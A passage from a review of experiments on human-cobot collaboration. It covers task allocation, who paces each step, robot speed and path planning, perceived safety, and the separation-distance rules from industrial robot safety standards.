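The difficulty of the decision probably accounts for much of the disagreement. In the Lego experiment, dividing the work well meant solving a scheduling problem with three team members, shared stations and deadlines, which took participants about five minutes. In the lollipop experiment, people only had to decide who would do each step, with no time limit and no wrong answers. Competing demands also seem to matter, because in the cube experiment 31 of the 40 people who had a puzzle to solve wanted the robot to choose.

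But people don't always prefer to avoid the effort. Participants in the laboratory experiment by Tausch and colleagues found it more demanding to divide the work themselves, but still wanted a say. Effort may put people off only when it is heavy, or when software would clearly do a better job. The cube experiment varied both who made the decision and how difficult it was. When the decision was harder because participants had to match numbers as well as colours, they were less likely to want the robot to choose. But picking a cube is a small decision even with the numbers, and neither the Lego experiment nor the lollipop experiment varied how hard it was to divide the work.

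The experiments also measured different things. Gombolay and colleagues asked mainly about the robot and the team, including whether people would work with the robot again. Tausch's experiments measured how much autonomy people felt they had and how satisfied they were with how the decision was made. A person could feel freer when dividing the work and still want to hand that job to a robot that does it in 30 seconds. The Lego questionnaire had no question about feeling free, so its results don't show that people felt just as free under the robot's schedule.

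Partial control also differed between the experiments. In the Lego experiment, participants first had to choose their own jobs, and the robot then planned around them. In the laboratory experiment by Tausch and colleagues, people began with a complete plan and changed it only if they wanted to. This second arrangement spares people most of the scheduling work and still lets them make the final decision. Some participants in the Lego experiment suggested that the robot assign the work and people override it if they became bored or overwhelmed. Gombolay and colleagues did not test this option, so their experiment ruled out only one form of partial control.

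At the gearbox station, the cobot's software would suggest who should fit each part, and the worker could swap tasks before starting. For a familiar gearbox with few parts, the worker might be just as happy to plan the work alone. The case for starting from the software's plan grows stronger with more people, robots and deadlines to coordinate.

### What short sessions can't show about a job

Gombolay and colleagues recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from 90 minutes of building Lego. They acknowledge that the participants were students and young professionals whose livelihoods were not at risk from robots, and that factory workers might care more about having control. One participant who preferred the manual condition wrote that there is "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

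People's preferences could change in either direction over time. A worker who plans the same job every day would get faster at planning it, so the robot would save less time than it did for beginners. But planning might become a chore once it was no longer new. The participants also had no planning skills from years of work to lose, and no robot gave them the dullest task every day for months. The cube experiment resembles a job even less, since each run lasted less than two minutes on average.

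An employer could also use a robot's schedule to make people work faster, monitor them or cut staff. In the experiments, handing over the decision had none of these consequences, and the scheduling software in the Lego experiment allowed for participants working faster or slower than expected. Workers who object to a robot assigning their tasks may be objecting to how their employer would use it, which laboratory volunteers don't have to worry about.

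The experiments also provide little evidence about oversight. The software in the Lego experiment produced good schedules, so participants had little to correct. The cube robot sometimes made mistakes, and participants rated afterwards whether it had made any. Their ratings differed depending on whether they also had to solve the puzzle, but the ratings don't show how many of its mistakes they noticed or whether they corrected them in time. People's willingness to let a robot assign the work therefore doesn't show whether they would notice if it gave two people the same job or gave one person more than they could safely do.

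## Experiments on who starts and paces each step, and pooled results

After a worker and a cobot have divided a job, something still has to trigger each of the cobot's steps. Suppose that at the gearbox station the cobot places the housing and the worker bolts it down. The cobot could fetch the next part when the worker presses a button, or after a set time. The tasks and their order would be the same either way, but the worker would control the timing only with the button and would otherwise have to follow the cobot's.

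Switching between these arrangements in an experiment often changes more than who is in control. A cobot that doesn't wait for people may also hurry them, shorten their pauses or make them monitor it. Several experiments suggest that people feel worse when the cobot starts each step, but it is harder to tell which of these changes is responsible.

### Waiting for the person's signal

In *Stress in manual and autonomous modes of collaboration with a cobot*, 45 students worked with a cobot in two modes. In manual mode, the student started each step by touching a button on the controller or a sensor on the arm. In autonomous mode, the student started the cobot once and then kept pace with it as it repeated its sequence. The students were 19 to 28 years old, mostly on technical courses, and none had worked with a cobot before.

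Their heart rates were higher in the autonomous mode, and their scores for "secondary appraisal" were lower. This measure combines people's confidence in their own abilities with their expectation of being in control, so a lower score means that they felt less able to cope with the situation. It does not mean low stress, although the paper also calls the measure "secondary stress appraisal". Both results count against the autonomous mode.

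However, the appraisal result partly reflects what the questionnaire measured, which was expected control. The autonomous mode gave people less control, so scores should be lower even if nobody minded. Pollak and colleagues also predicted a difference in primary appraisal (how threatening or challenging people find the situation), but their abstract does not report one.

Heart rate doesn't rely on self-report, but it rises with physical effort as well as stress. In the manual mode, people can rest by delaying their signal. In the autonomous mode, the cobot keeps going, so they may move faster or pause less. The abstract doesn't mention matching pace or physical effort between the modes. If these weren't matched, the higher heart rate could come from losing control, working harder, or both.

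In *User Experience and Physiological Response in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Gervasi, Aliev and colleagues (2022) asked people directly about safety and trust. Their 42 participants, aged 28 on average, worked with a small robot arm to attach two flanges to a base. The arm put each flange in place in turn, and the participant fastened it with two screws and nuts. The arm then took the finished part away.

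In half of the trials, the participant pressed a button after fastening each flange to make the arm continue. In the other half, there was no button, and the arm continued after 25 seconds. Each participant completed 12 trials in random order, covering both kinds of timing at three arm speeds and two distances. After each trial, they rated seven statements about the interaction, such as "I felt the interaction was not safe", on a seven-point scale.

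All seven ratings were worse without the button. People felt less safe and less comfortable, found the robot less trustworthy and less helpful, and thought they and the robot worked together less naturally, efficiently and fluently. They also reported less pleasant emotions and felt more agitated. Moving the robot's workspace from 40 to 30 centimetres from the participant's chest significantly changed only the trustworthiness rating. Arm speed, covered in the next section, had wider effects, including on how safe people felt.

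A button that people pressed only twice per trial affected surprisingly many ratings. But the automatic mode was crude, because the arm followed a timer whether or not the participant had finished. A participant who fastened a flange in 15 seconds had to wait another ten, and one who needed 30 would still have had their hands on the part when the arm started moving again.

A cobot with a camera could check that both screws were in before it continued. It would be more automated than the cobot with the timer, because it would also detect when the person had finished, but it would hurry people less. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence against fixed timing than against automation in general. Comparing the button, the timer and the camera in one experiment would show how much of the discomfort came from the timer.

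### Separating control from pace

Van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023) tested whether control matters when everyone has the same time to do the job. In *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, they gave 20 people a tile-laying task with a two-armed cobot. The participants averaged 39 years old, and 14 had jobs, which makes them more like a factory workforce than most groups in this research.

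Each board had two rows of six slots. The participant filled one row and the cobot filled the other, and facing tiles had to be the same colour. Before placing a tile, the participant counted the Ts printed on its back, and the tile fitted only if the count was right. This small mental task made sure the cobot was always quicker than the participant.

| Arrangement | Who chose the order | How the cobot worked | Participant's average time per tile |
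|---|---|---|---|
| Person leads | Participant | Followed with a matching tile, without holding the person up | 6.8 seconds |
| Fast robot leads | Cobot | Stayed one tile ahead | 7.5 seconds |
| Slow robot leads | Cobot | Waited for the person to place each tile before placing its next one | 8.5 seconds |

The arm moved at the same speed in all three arrangements, which differed only in when it started moving. Participants completed ten boards per arrangement, with 90 seconds for each, and waited if they finished a board early. This left little room for output to differ between arrangements.

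People reported a lower workload when they led than when the fast robot led, with statistically significant differences on all five scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Slowing the robot down while leaving it in the lead significantly reduced only mental demand and time pressure. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that pace had a less prominent effect than control.

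That comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers counted any p-value below 0.05 as significant, but testing five scales makes it more likely that at least one result is due to chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.01. By that standard, letting the person lead reduced two scales instead of five (mental demand and time pressure), and slowing the robot reduced one instead of two (time pressure). The article compares each of these arrangements with the fast robot but doesn't report a comparison between them, which would be the direct way to find out which helped more.

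Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people can find the same job easier when they lead it. Extra rest is unlikely to explain this. People who led saved about four seconds over six tiles, which they could spend waiting for the next board. But people took longest per tile with the slow robot, so they had the least rest between boards, and they still reported less mental demand and time pressure than with the fast robot.

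A better alternative explanation is that people who led could ignore the cobot. Coloured marks on the board showed them which tile went where, and the cobot adjusted to whatever they did. When the cobot led, they had to watch which colour it picked and where it put the tile. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that having to follow the robot, which may also have seemed less predictable, added to mental demand and time pressure. If so, leading was easier partly because people had one less thing to watch. That is welcome in a tile task where the cobot makes no important mistakes, but a worker who has stopped looking at the arm would be slow to notice a wrongly placed bearing.

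The workload ratings seem to reflect a general impression of the work as well as separate demands. People rated physical demand lower when they led, although they handled the same number of tiles. The ratings also don't measure acceptance, because nobody asked the participants which arrangement they would keep. A person might prefer a demanding one if it were more interesting or let them go home earlier.

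### When automatic pacing is faster

Van Dijk and colleagues held output constant, which removed the main reason a company would have for letting a cobot set the pace. Speed could vary in another experiment, in which 58 people took turns with a robot arm to assemble a miniature lamppost. In one group, the arm waited for the person's signal before each of its turns, and in the other it ran on its own. Assembly was 22.3% faster when the arm ran on its own, but trust ratings were 4.6% higher when people gave the signal.

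The gain in speed is considerable, but a 4.6% difference in trust between two separate groups could easily be due to chance. Mental workload did not differ significantly either. The groups were also about equally quick to press a button when they heard a sound, which is a test of spare attention. Automatic pacing therefore did not clearly add to mental demands in this task. The tile experiment may have found added demands because it compared the same people under each arrangement, which makes small differences easier to detect, or because its robot-led arrangements forced people to watch the cobot.

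*Effect of Automation Level on Cognitive Workload* (Champagne, 2022) also found that output increased with automation. Ratings of cognitive effort averaged 57.5% at the higher levels of automation and 45.3% at the lower level, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). In *Relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress* (2024), 25 people did an assembly task with a cobot at two speeds. They believed they could be more productive at the higher speed but experienced a higher workload.

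In Gombolay and colleagues' Lego experiment, people were most willing to work with the robot when it assigned all the jobs, which is the opposite of van Dijk's result. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that handing over control clearly improved performance in the Lego experiment but did not improve it in their own. On this account, people accept less control if they benefit from giving it up.

But it probably matters what workers get from the time a robot saves. The Lego robot saved time mostly by sparing people several minutes of tedious planning, which benefits them directly. A cobot that starts each step without waiting saves time by shortening the gaps between steps, which a worker may use to stretch, check the last part or think about the next one. Shortening those gaps mostly benefits the employer, unless the worker is paid by the piece or can leave when the batch is finished. No experiment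 here compares the two kinds of saving, so this explanation is untested.

### When a less automated cobot gets in the way

*Usability of Human-Robot Interaction within Textile Production* (Dammers, Vervier and colleagues, 2022) found little sign that people feel freest with the least automated cobot. The study compared three ways of shaping glass-fibre fabric over a mould, a process used to make light, strong parts for products such as aircraft and cars. This process is hard to automate because cloth wrinkles and shifts unpredictably.

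In the most automated arrangement, the participant laid the fabric on the mould and the cobot pressed it into shape with a roller, while the participant checked its work and corrected faults. In the middle arrangement, the cobot smoothed some areas with a squeegee and the participant did the rest. In the least automated, the cobot only held one side of the fabric in a clamp, and the participant moved the arm into position by hand and shaped the fabric. Dammers and her co-authors name the arrangements by the amount of collaboration, so the one they call "high" is the least automated.

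All 21 participants tried each arrangement. They were men aged 21 to 35 with a lot of experience with textiles, and nearly all had a background in mechanical engineering. The table gives their average ratings and the number of comments about the robot limiting their freedom of action.

| Measure | Cobot does most of the shaping | Cobot and person each shape part | Cobot only holds the fabric |
|---|---|---|---|
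| Sense of control (out of 6) | 4.74 | 4.95 | 5.05 |
| Worker autonomy (out of 6) | 3.62 | 3.54 | 3.93 |
| Satisfaction with the result (out of 6) | 3.77 | 3.88 | 3.93 |
| Mental effort (out of 10) | 2.95 | 2.14 | 3.67 |
| Physical effort (out of 10) | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.76 |
| Comments about limited freedom | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Participants' sense of control rose slightly as the cobot did less, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.348), and neither were the differences in worker autonomy and satisfaction. With 21 participants, the study was too small to rule out modest effects, but it doesn't provide evidence that a less automated cobot makes people feel more in control.

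It also can't show whether people felt safer. Dammers and colleagues combined answers to four statements into one control score. One statement was "I was afraid that the cobot would hurt me". The others concerned whether the cobot responded to touch, whether its movements were predictable, and whether the participant felt in control. A change in fear might therefore not show in the combined score.

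The clearest differences were in effort. People reported significantly more mental and physical effort when the cobot only held the fabric than when they shared the shaping with it. The paper's discussion describes the middle arrangement as one of two that demanded more effort, but its average effort ratings were the lowest. These averages give some support to a middle level of automation, though effort ratings were low in every arrangement.

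Participants' comments help explain why doing more of the work didn't make them feel much freer. Seventeen liked having the clamp as a third hand, but it attached the arm to the fabric they were trying to shape, and people complained about unwanted movements and awkward operation. A worker could therefore have more say over a task but less room to move. Each arrangement also used a different tool, and participants found the roller good for corners and the squeegee good for flat surfaces, so some of their reactions were to the tools.

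Dammers and colleagues asked about willingness to use the cobot only once, after participants had tried all three arrangements, so the study can't show which arrangement made people most willing to use it. People were more willing if they thought the cobot worked well (correlation 0.68) or was fun to use (0.67). Trust and ease of use did not significantly predict willingness. Participants with more textile experience were less willing, perhaps because they already had their own way of working. Reactance theory predicts something similar, since people with an established method have more freedom to lose, but a correlation among 21 men at one institute is weak evidence for it.

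### What reviews of many experiments find

Experiments this small can produce different results by chance alone, so it helps to look at many of them together. Hopko and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, chosen from 1,102 published between 2000 and 2020, but did not calculate average effects. Trust was the most common subject, followed by mental workload in 19 papers and anxiety in 15. Most of the papers changed something about the robot and recorded how people reacted. Few examined how those reactions affected the work, for example whether anxious people made more mistakes.

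Only 18 of the 61 papers described how participants learned to use the robot. In four, participants could practise until they were satisfied; in eleven, they got limited practice or simplified examples; and in three, they got only an overview or a video. Many of the reactions in this research may therefore be first impressions. This is a particular problem for experiments on timing, because a newcomer who doesn't know when the arm will move has more reason to want a button to start each step than someone who has learned the robot's timing.

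*Let's Work Together* (Ötting, Masjutin and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier results. It reports averages from 380 effect sizes in 81 experiments on robots at work. An effect size expresses a difference on a common scale, so researchers can combine results measured in different units, such as trust ratings and times in seconds. One common effect size, *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If people rate one robot 5 and another 4 on average, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is 0.5.

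Ötting and colleagues used a three-level model because results from the same participants are not independent. If 20 people who happened to like robots provided five results, all five would probably look good. The model separates chance variation in each result from differences between results within an experiment and differences between experiments. This keeps an experiment from counting as several simply because it used several questionnaires.

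They first combined all the outcomes into a general measure of success, which included task performance, cooperation, satisfaction, acceptance, trust, mental workload and situation awareness. The robot's autonomy had a significant effect on this measure, as did its adaptability, the feedback it gave, and how clearly its design showed what people could do with it. Its appearance had no significant effect.

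The effects differed by outcome. The features of the robot's interface and control system affected performance and satisfaction, but had no significant effect on trust or situation awareness. Among the specific effects, autonomy affected mental workload, while adaptability affected cooperation and acceptance. The overall result for autonomy therefore does not show that people want a more automated robot, because a team can succeed by finishing sooner whether or not its human members would choose to work that way again.

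The link between adaptability and acceptance may help to explain the experiments on timing. The arm with the 25-second timer was more automated than the arm with the button, but less adaptable, because it couldn't adjust to how long a person took. The same is partly true of the tile task, where the cobot followed the person's choices in one arrangement and made the person follow its own in the others. People may have disliked the machines' rigidity rather than their automation. The meta-analysis can't confirm this, because it combines many kinds of robot and task, but it gives designers a reason to try making an automatic cobot more responsive before making it less automatic.

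In an earlier conference presentation, *My workmate the robot*, Ötting, Masjutin and Maier (2019) reported preliminary results on the effects of how much assistance a robot provides, based on 41 effect sizes from 11 studies. The average effect on the success of the interaction was *d* = 0.54. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts the average person in the better condition ahead of about 70% of people in the other. The only outcomes with significant effects were performance (*d* = 0.65) and satisfaction (*d* = 0.72).

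These figures don't establish how automation affects acceptance. They come from a small part of an unfinished analysis, and a robot can provide more assistance without making more decisions, for example by lifting heavier parts on command. Ötting and colleagues also warn that the averages could be too high, because many of the original studies gave statistics only for significant results.

### How an average can hide opposite effects

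The preliminary analysis also found that the effects varied strongly between results. This variation matters as much as the average, because more assistance could make things worse in some cases even if it helps on average. For example, if the true effects had an average of 0.54 and an illustrative standard deviation of 0.5, about one in seven would be below zero.

The problem is greater when researchers use one word for different things. Kim and colleagues found six groups of definitions of robot autonomy, and the experiments in this section and the last differ even within the most common group. Autonomy can mean that the robot plans everyone's work, chooses the next part, starts without a signal or sets the pace. In *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), autonomy means how much a robot helps a person who is controlling it remotely. The level of autonomy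 affected both trust and perceived mental load among the 24 participants. But a remote operator is out of the robot arm's reach, so the result is weak evidence about someone working beside it.

Suppose there are ten equally large experiments on acceptance. In five, the robot takes over tedious planning, and acceptance rises by 0.5. In the other five, the robot starts each step on a timer, and acceptance falls by 0.5. A meta-analysis would find an average effect of zero, even though autonomy mattered in every experiment. If seven of the ten were about planning, the average would be 0.2, which would look like a small benefit even though no experiment found an effect that small.

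This could explain why the 2020 meta-analysis found no effect of autonomy on trust. It's also possible that autonomy has little effect on trust, or that too few experiments measured it well. Statistics on variation would show that the results disagree, but not why. To find out why, researchers would have to group the experiments by what the robot took over, whether it adjusted to the person, and whether handing over control saved the person effort, and then calculate an average for each group. Those averages would still be very uncertain, because only a handful of experiments test who starts each step, and most of them measure something other than acceptance.

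## Experiments on robot movement and perceived safety

Even workers who have agreed to the division of work and control its pace have to share the bench with a moving arm. An engineer can program the arm's path in advance, or software can plan a new path whenever the worker gets in the way. Planning in real time is a higher level of automation because the robot selects its movements as well as carrying them out. Workers might feel safer because the arm steers around them, or less safe because they can't predict where it will go next.

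It is hard to separate the effect of a robot's level of automation on perceived safety from the effect of its speed, because an arm that plans its own path usually also moves at a different speed. The speeds differ because safety rules link how fast a robot may move to how far away people are.

### The distance a cobot has to keep

Speed and separation monitoring is designed to keep a moving robot from ever hitting anyone. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops early enough to be still by the time that person could reach it. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) describes how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated part of that specification.

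Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula for the distance the robot must keep:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person could walk while the robot reacts and stops. If the sensors don't measure the person's speed, the formula uses 1.6 metres per second.
- S_r is how far the robot travels during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
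- S_s is how far it travels while braking.
- C is how far a hand or arm could reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

In an example with invented figures, a robot arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second could cover 0.64 metres in that time. The arm travels 0.10 metres while reacting and 0.15 metres while braking. Adding 0.20 metres for reach and measurement errors brings the required separation to 1.09 metres.

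If the same arm moved at half the speed and braked equally hard, it would stop in 0.15 seconds, and the distance would shrink to about 0.69 metres. A slower arm can therefore work closer to people. Below half a metre, the rule becomes stricter because the assumed human speed rises to 2.0 metres per second, as Bricher and Müller (2025) explain in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*.

The distance for a real cobot can be much shorter. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for the UR10e, a common cobot arm, without allowances for reach or for errors in locating the person. This figure looks optimistic because it is based on the arm stopping from 5 metres per second within 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. With steady braking, the arm would travel 25 centimetres in that time.

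Factories often use fixed zones instead of continuously recalculating the distance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes work cells in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field close to the robot and a warning field around that field. The robot slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field and stops if they enter the protective field.

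None of these calculations include how safe people feel near the arm.

### Fixed paths and real-time planning

*Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction* (Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of movement directly. The 48 participants were students and staff at a university in Kazakhstan. They sat at a table sorting small parts and driving screws while a light cobot arm moved cubes from one side of them to the other. Cameras tracked markers on a suit each participant wore, which gave the robot's software the position of their body.

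The cobot ran in four versions for four minutes each, always with speed and separation monitoring. In the fixed-path version, the arm kept to one route and slowed down or stopped when the participant was too close. In the real-time version, the software recalculated the whole movement every 50 milliseconds and could move the arm around or above the participant. The other two versions added a slowdown when the participant's heart rate rose. Every possible order of the four versions occurred equally often.

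The cobot was much more productive with real-time planning, taking 11.8 seconds on average to move a cube, compared with 20.0 seconds on the fixed path. It could move faster because it kept further from the person, as the formula implies.

The evidence on perceived safety was much less clear. Heart rate, nervousness and ratings of calm and relaxation did not differ significantly between the fixed-path and real-time versions. But when participants ranked all four versions at the end from safest (1) to least safe (4), they ranked the fixed path as significantly safer than real-time planning, with averages of 2.15 and 2.77.

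A ranking can reveal small differences that separate ratings miss, but it can't show that anyone felt unsafe. The calmness ratings, which averaged 4.31 out of 5 for the fixed path, suggest that few did. The real-time arm was harder to predict and sometimes moved faster. Either could explain its lower ranking, so the result doesn't show that people minded the planning itself.

Experience with robots made no significant difference. But only 14 of the 48 participants had worked with robots often, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

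In another experiment, replanning seemed to help. In *Does it Feel Safer?*, Renz, Dargahi Nobari and colleagues (2024) had 20 male engineering students build wooden toys while a robot arm brought them parts. The arm's standard controller stopped only if it hit something. A second controller replanned the path ten times a second to avoid the participant, treating them as stationary. A third also predicted where they would move over the next 0.4 seconds.

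Participants reported a lower task load with the controller that treated them as still than with the standard one, but the predictive controller had no significant advantage over the standard one. Renz and colleagues suggest that the predictive controller dodged movements people never made, which would have looked strange to them. This explanation is speculative, because the two replanning controllers (the predictive one and the one that treated people as still) did not differ significantly from each other. The overall test for an effect of the controller was also borderline (p = 0.0504), and the analysis counted each person's results from a separate-workspace task three times.

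The two experiments compared real-time planning with different baselines, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Tusseyeva's fixed-path arm slowed down for people, whereas the standard controller in the toy experiment did not respond to them until contact. People may mainly want the arm to respond to them, and care less whether it brakes or changes course.

Hopko and colleagues describe research in which people were more comfortable with a cobot that tried to predict their next action, but had a higher mental workload as they tried to work with it efficiently.

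### The effect of speed

Speed often changes along with planning, so it helps to know the effect of speed alone. The largest experiment in this section comes mainly from researchers at NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute. Haney, Ammons and Choi (2025), in *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, asked 56 people to pick up blue objects from a virtual table while a virtual robot arm picked up red ones. The images surrounded participants on three walls and the floor, and the researchers placed the objects so that the person's and robot's arms had to cross paths. Participants averaged 25 years old, and all had worked in manufacturing, warehousing or a stockroom.

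Each person completed 27 short trials, one for each combination of three arm sizes, three speeds and three numbers of joints. Arms with more joints moved more smoothly.

| Average rating | 60 degrees per second | 120 degrees per second | 180 degrees per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear (1 to 6) | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Surprise (1 to 6) | 1.19 | 1.37 | 1.65 |
| Trust (0 to 100) | 90.5 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
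| Mental workload | 38.2 | 40.8 | 47.5 |

Fear, surprise and workload all rose with speed, but fear stayed near the bottom of the scale even at the fastest speed, and trust barely changed. The increase in workload came largely from time pressure. Frustration was highest at the slowest speed, so slowing a robot down also has a drawback for the person beside it. Speed had no significant effect on how long participants took.

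The number of joints had no significant overall effect on fear, surprise or trust. Participants were slightly more afraid of the large arm than the small one (1.44 compared with 1.35), but this may be another effect of speed. Speed was set in degrees of rotation per second, and the tip of a longer arm travels farther with each degree. If both arms were fully stretched and turning at 60 degrees per second, the small arm's tip would move at about 0.5 metres per second and the large arm's at about 1.4.

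Haney and colleagues note that these speeds exceeded the limits in current standards, and take the low fear scores to mean that people felt safe. However, participants knew that the virtual arm could not hit them. Earlier research suggests that people react similarly to virtual and physical robots, but an experiment in which nobody can get hurt is poorly suited to finding the speed at which people start to fear injury. The differences in fear scores between speeds are more informative than the low averages, and might be larger beside a real arm.

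Experiments with physical robots also find that speed matters, though not always for perceived safety. In *Pilot Study on the Relationship Between Acceptance of Collaborative Robots and Stress* (2024), the 25 participants felt more productive when their cobot worked fast, but they also felt more heavily loaded and more stressed. Their skin conductance rose further above its resting level at that speed, and the size of the rise was related to how stressed they felt. A faster cobot could thus seem both more useful and more stressful, the kind of conflict that appraisal theory describes.

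Speed seems to matter more than small changes in distance, as it did for perceived safety in the flange-assembly experiment by Gervasi and colleagues. In *Beyond Physical Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration*, 25 people restocked shelves with a cobot at three speeds and two distances. High speed made the work feel more demanding and led to more errors, particularly when the cobot was near. Larger changes in distance can still have an effect, and *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which people showed more signs of stress one metre from a robot than at 1.5 or two metres.

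Results differ between experiments. Haney and colleagues cite a 2024 assembly study in which robot speed did not affect perceived safety or workload, though people found a faster robot more helpful and slightly less comfortable.

### Robots that slow down for people

If speed makes people uncomfortable mainly when the arm is close, a robot could slow down only then. Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* with 16 people who built small Lego models and handed them to a robot arm. They compared an adaptive robot with one that kept the same speed and path throughout. The adaptive robot chose among four speeds, from 30% to 100% of the maximum for the task, according to the person's distance. It also steered around anyone closer than 40 centimetres.

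Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred the adaptive robot, although three of them said they would probably choose the non-adaptive one if they had a demanding target. Average workload was significantly lower with adaptation (8.4) than without it (9.7). Six people said without prompting that they felt safer with the adaptive robot.

The robot responded only to distance, although the paper presents it as responding to people's mental state. The researchers measured participants' pupils, which widen with mental effort, to evaluate the robot, not to control it.

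The adaptive robot was also slower, averaging 67% of the other robot's speed. Without a third robot moving at a constant 67%, the experiment can't show whether people liked the adaptation or just the lower speed. Expectations may also have contributed, because the researchers explained the adaptive features beforehand. One participant felt safer because "it is programmed to make me feel safer", while five said they hadn't consciously noticed the robot adapting as they worked.

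*Flow in human-robot collaboration* includes the slow comparison that Hostettler's experiment lacked, although it varied the cobot's production rate. On a 20-point scale, time pressure averaged 4.7 at the slow rate, 10.5 at the fast rate and 6.1 when the rate adapted to the person. Frustration was 5.4 at both fixed rates and 4.3 at the adaptive one. Slowness alone can't explain the lower frustration, because the slow cobot was as frustrating as the fast one. However, the difference is only about one point, and frustration is not the same as feeling unsafe.

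Adjusting a cobot's speed to the wrong signal may be worse than not adjusting it. In the heart-rate versions of Tusseyeva's experiment, the software lowered the cobot's speed limit by a quarter when a participant's heart rate rose ten beats a minute above their baseline, and by half at 20 beats above it. On the fixed path, participants felt slightly less calm with this feature than without it (4.08 compared with 4.31), and it did not make them feel safer with real-time planning either. Tusseyeva and colleagues suggest that the arm stopped more often, which made people nervous. Even a slow arm is hard to predict if it hesitates for no visible reason. However, the review of well-being and cognitive load cites another experiment in which adjusting speed to people's stress did reduce their stress.

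### Calm, comfort and predictability

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, tried to include people's sense of safety in a distance-based index that runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). They subtract the robot's stopping distance from the distance between the person and the robot, then rescale the result so that 0.46 metres scores 0 and 3.7 metres scores 1. They then raise this score to a power, ρ, chosen to match how safe each person said they felt.

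For example, a stationary robot 2.08 metres away is halfway along the scale, so the index is 0.5 when ρ = 1. For someone with ρ = 0.29, the index is 0.5 to the power of 0.29, or about 0.82. A lower ρ therefore describes a person who tolerates a closer robot.

The robot was a wheeled machine that transported people in a simulated rescue, not a cobot arm. The 61 participants had an average age of 20, and 31 played casualties while 30 watched as bystanders. The table shows how strongly their feelings correlated with the fitted index, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

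| Feeling about the robot | Bystanders | People the robot carried |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Calm | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Comfortable | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Found it predictable | 0.49 | 0.54 |

All of these correlations were statistically significant. Predictability correlated with perceived safety about as strongly as the emotions did, which fits the idea that people rank a replanning arm lower because they can't tell where it is going. But the correlations don't show that predictable movement makes people feel safe. Someone who already feels safe may judge the robot more generously, and the index was fitted to answers from the same questionnaire.

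The experiment also varied the robot's automation but did not test its effect. In some trials the robot drove itself at 0.3 or 0.75 metres per second, and in others a hidden operator steered it at 0.5 metres per second. Pandey and colleagues combined the trials to calculate each person's ρ. A simple comparison between modes would not have isolated the effect of automation, because each mode had a different speed.

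### Separating automation from speed and predictability

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a robot planning its own movements in real time. Fairly consistent evidence shows that faster arms raise workload and stress, and weaker evidence suggests that unpredictable arms feel less safe. Speed and unpredictability might account for everything people dislike about real-time planning.

Researchers could test whether speed explains the ranking by slowing Tusseyeva's real-time planner until it also took 20 seconds per cube. If people still ranked it as less safe, speed could not be the reason. To test whether people value a robot that responds to them, researchers could record an adaptive arm's movements with one participant and replay them to another in virtual reality. The path and speeds would be identical, but the arm would not be reacting to the second participant.

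A cobot can also automate a task without moving unpredictably. At the gearbox station, it could decide which part to fetch and still bring every part along the same route. A cobot that waits for a button press before each step could take a different route every time, so the more automated cobot might well feel safer. Designers could also keep real-time planning and make the arm's movements easier to follow, for instance with a signal before it moves.

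### Getting used to the robot

People generally became more comfortable within a single session. In Tusseyeva's experiment, average calmness rose from 3.91 for the first version each participant tried to 4.27 for the second. This increase of 0.36 is larger than the 0.23 difference between the fixed-path versions with and without heart-rate control. In the virtual-reality experiment by Haney and colleagues, fear and surprise fell over the 27 trials and trust rose.

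Pandey and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that repeated exposure made the people their robot carried feel less safe, because these participants' index fell from 0.88 on the first trial in each mode to 0.83 on the second. Yet the participants' own safety ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5. The index also depends on measured distance and speed, so it can fall while people report feeling safer. The ratings are more direct evidence of how safe people felt, and they agree with the other experiments. Bystanders' scores hardly changed on either measure.

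Tusseyeva's participants spent 16 minutes beside the moving cobot, the Lego assembly with Hostettler's robot took 45 seconds per condition, and no participant in either experiment had to go back to work beside the same arm the next day. Over months, a worker could learn a fixed path well enough to stop thinking about it. A path that changes with every movement of the worker's body is harder to learn, so the small difference in perceived safety might grow. It might also disappear if the worker learns that the arm always goes around them. A single near miss could undo the worker's confidence in either case.

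## Experiments on telling workers what the robot is doing

Workers may dislike an arm that plans its own path mainly because they can't tell where it will go next. If so, showing them its next move might reassure them without making the arm less automated. Researchers often claim more broadly that people will welcome a highly automated robot as long as it is transparent. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, for example, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues interpret earlier research as suggesting that more autonomy can increase trust, but only if the robot stays predictable and transparent.

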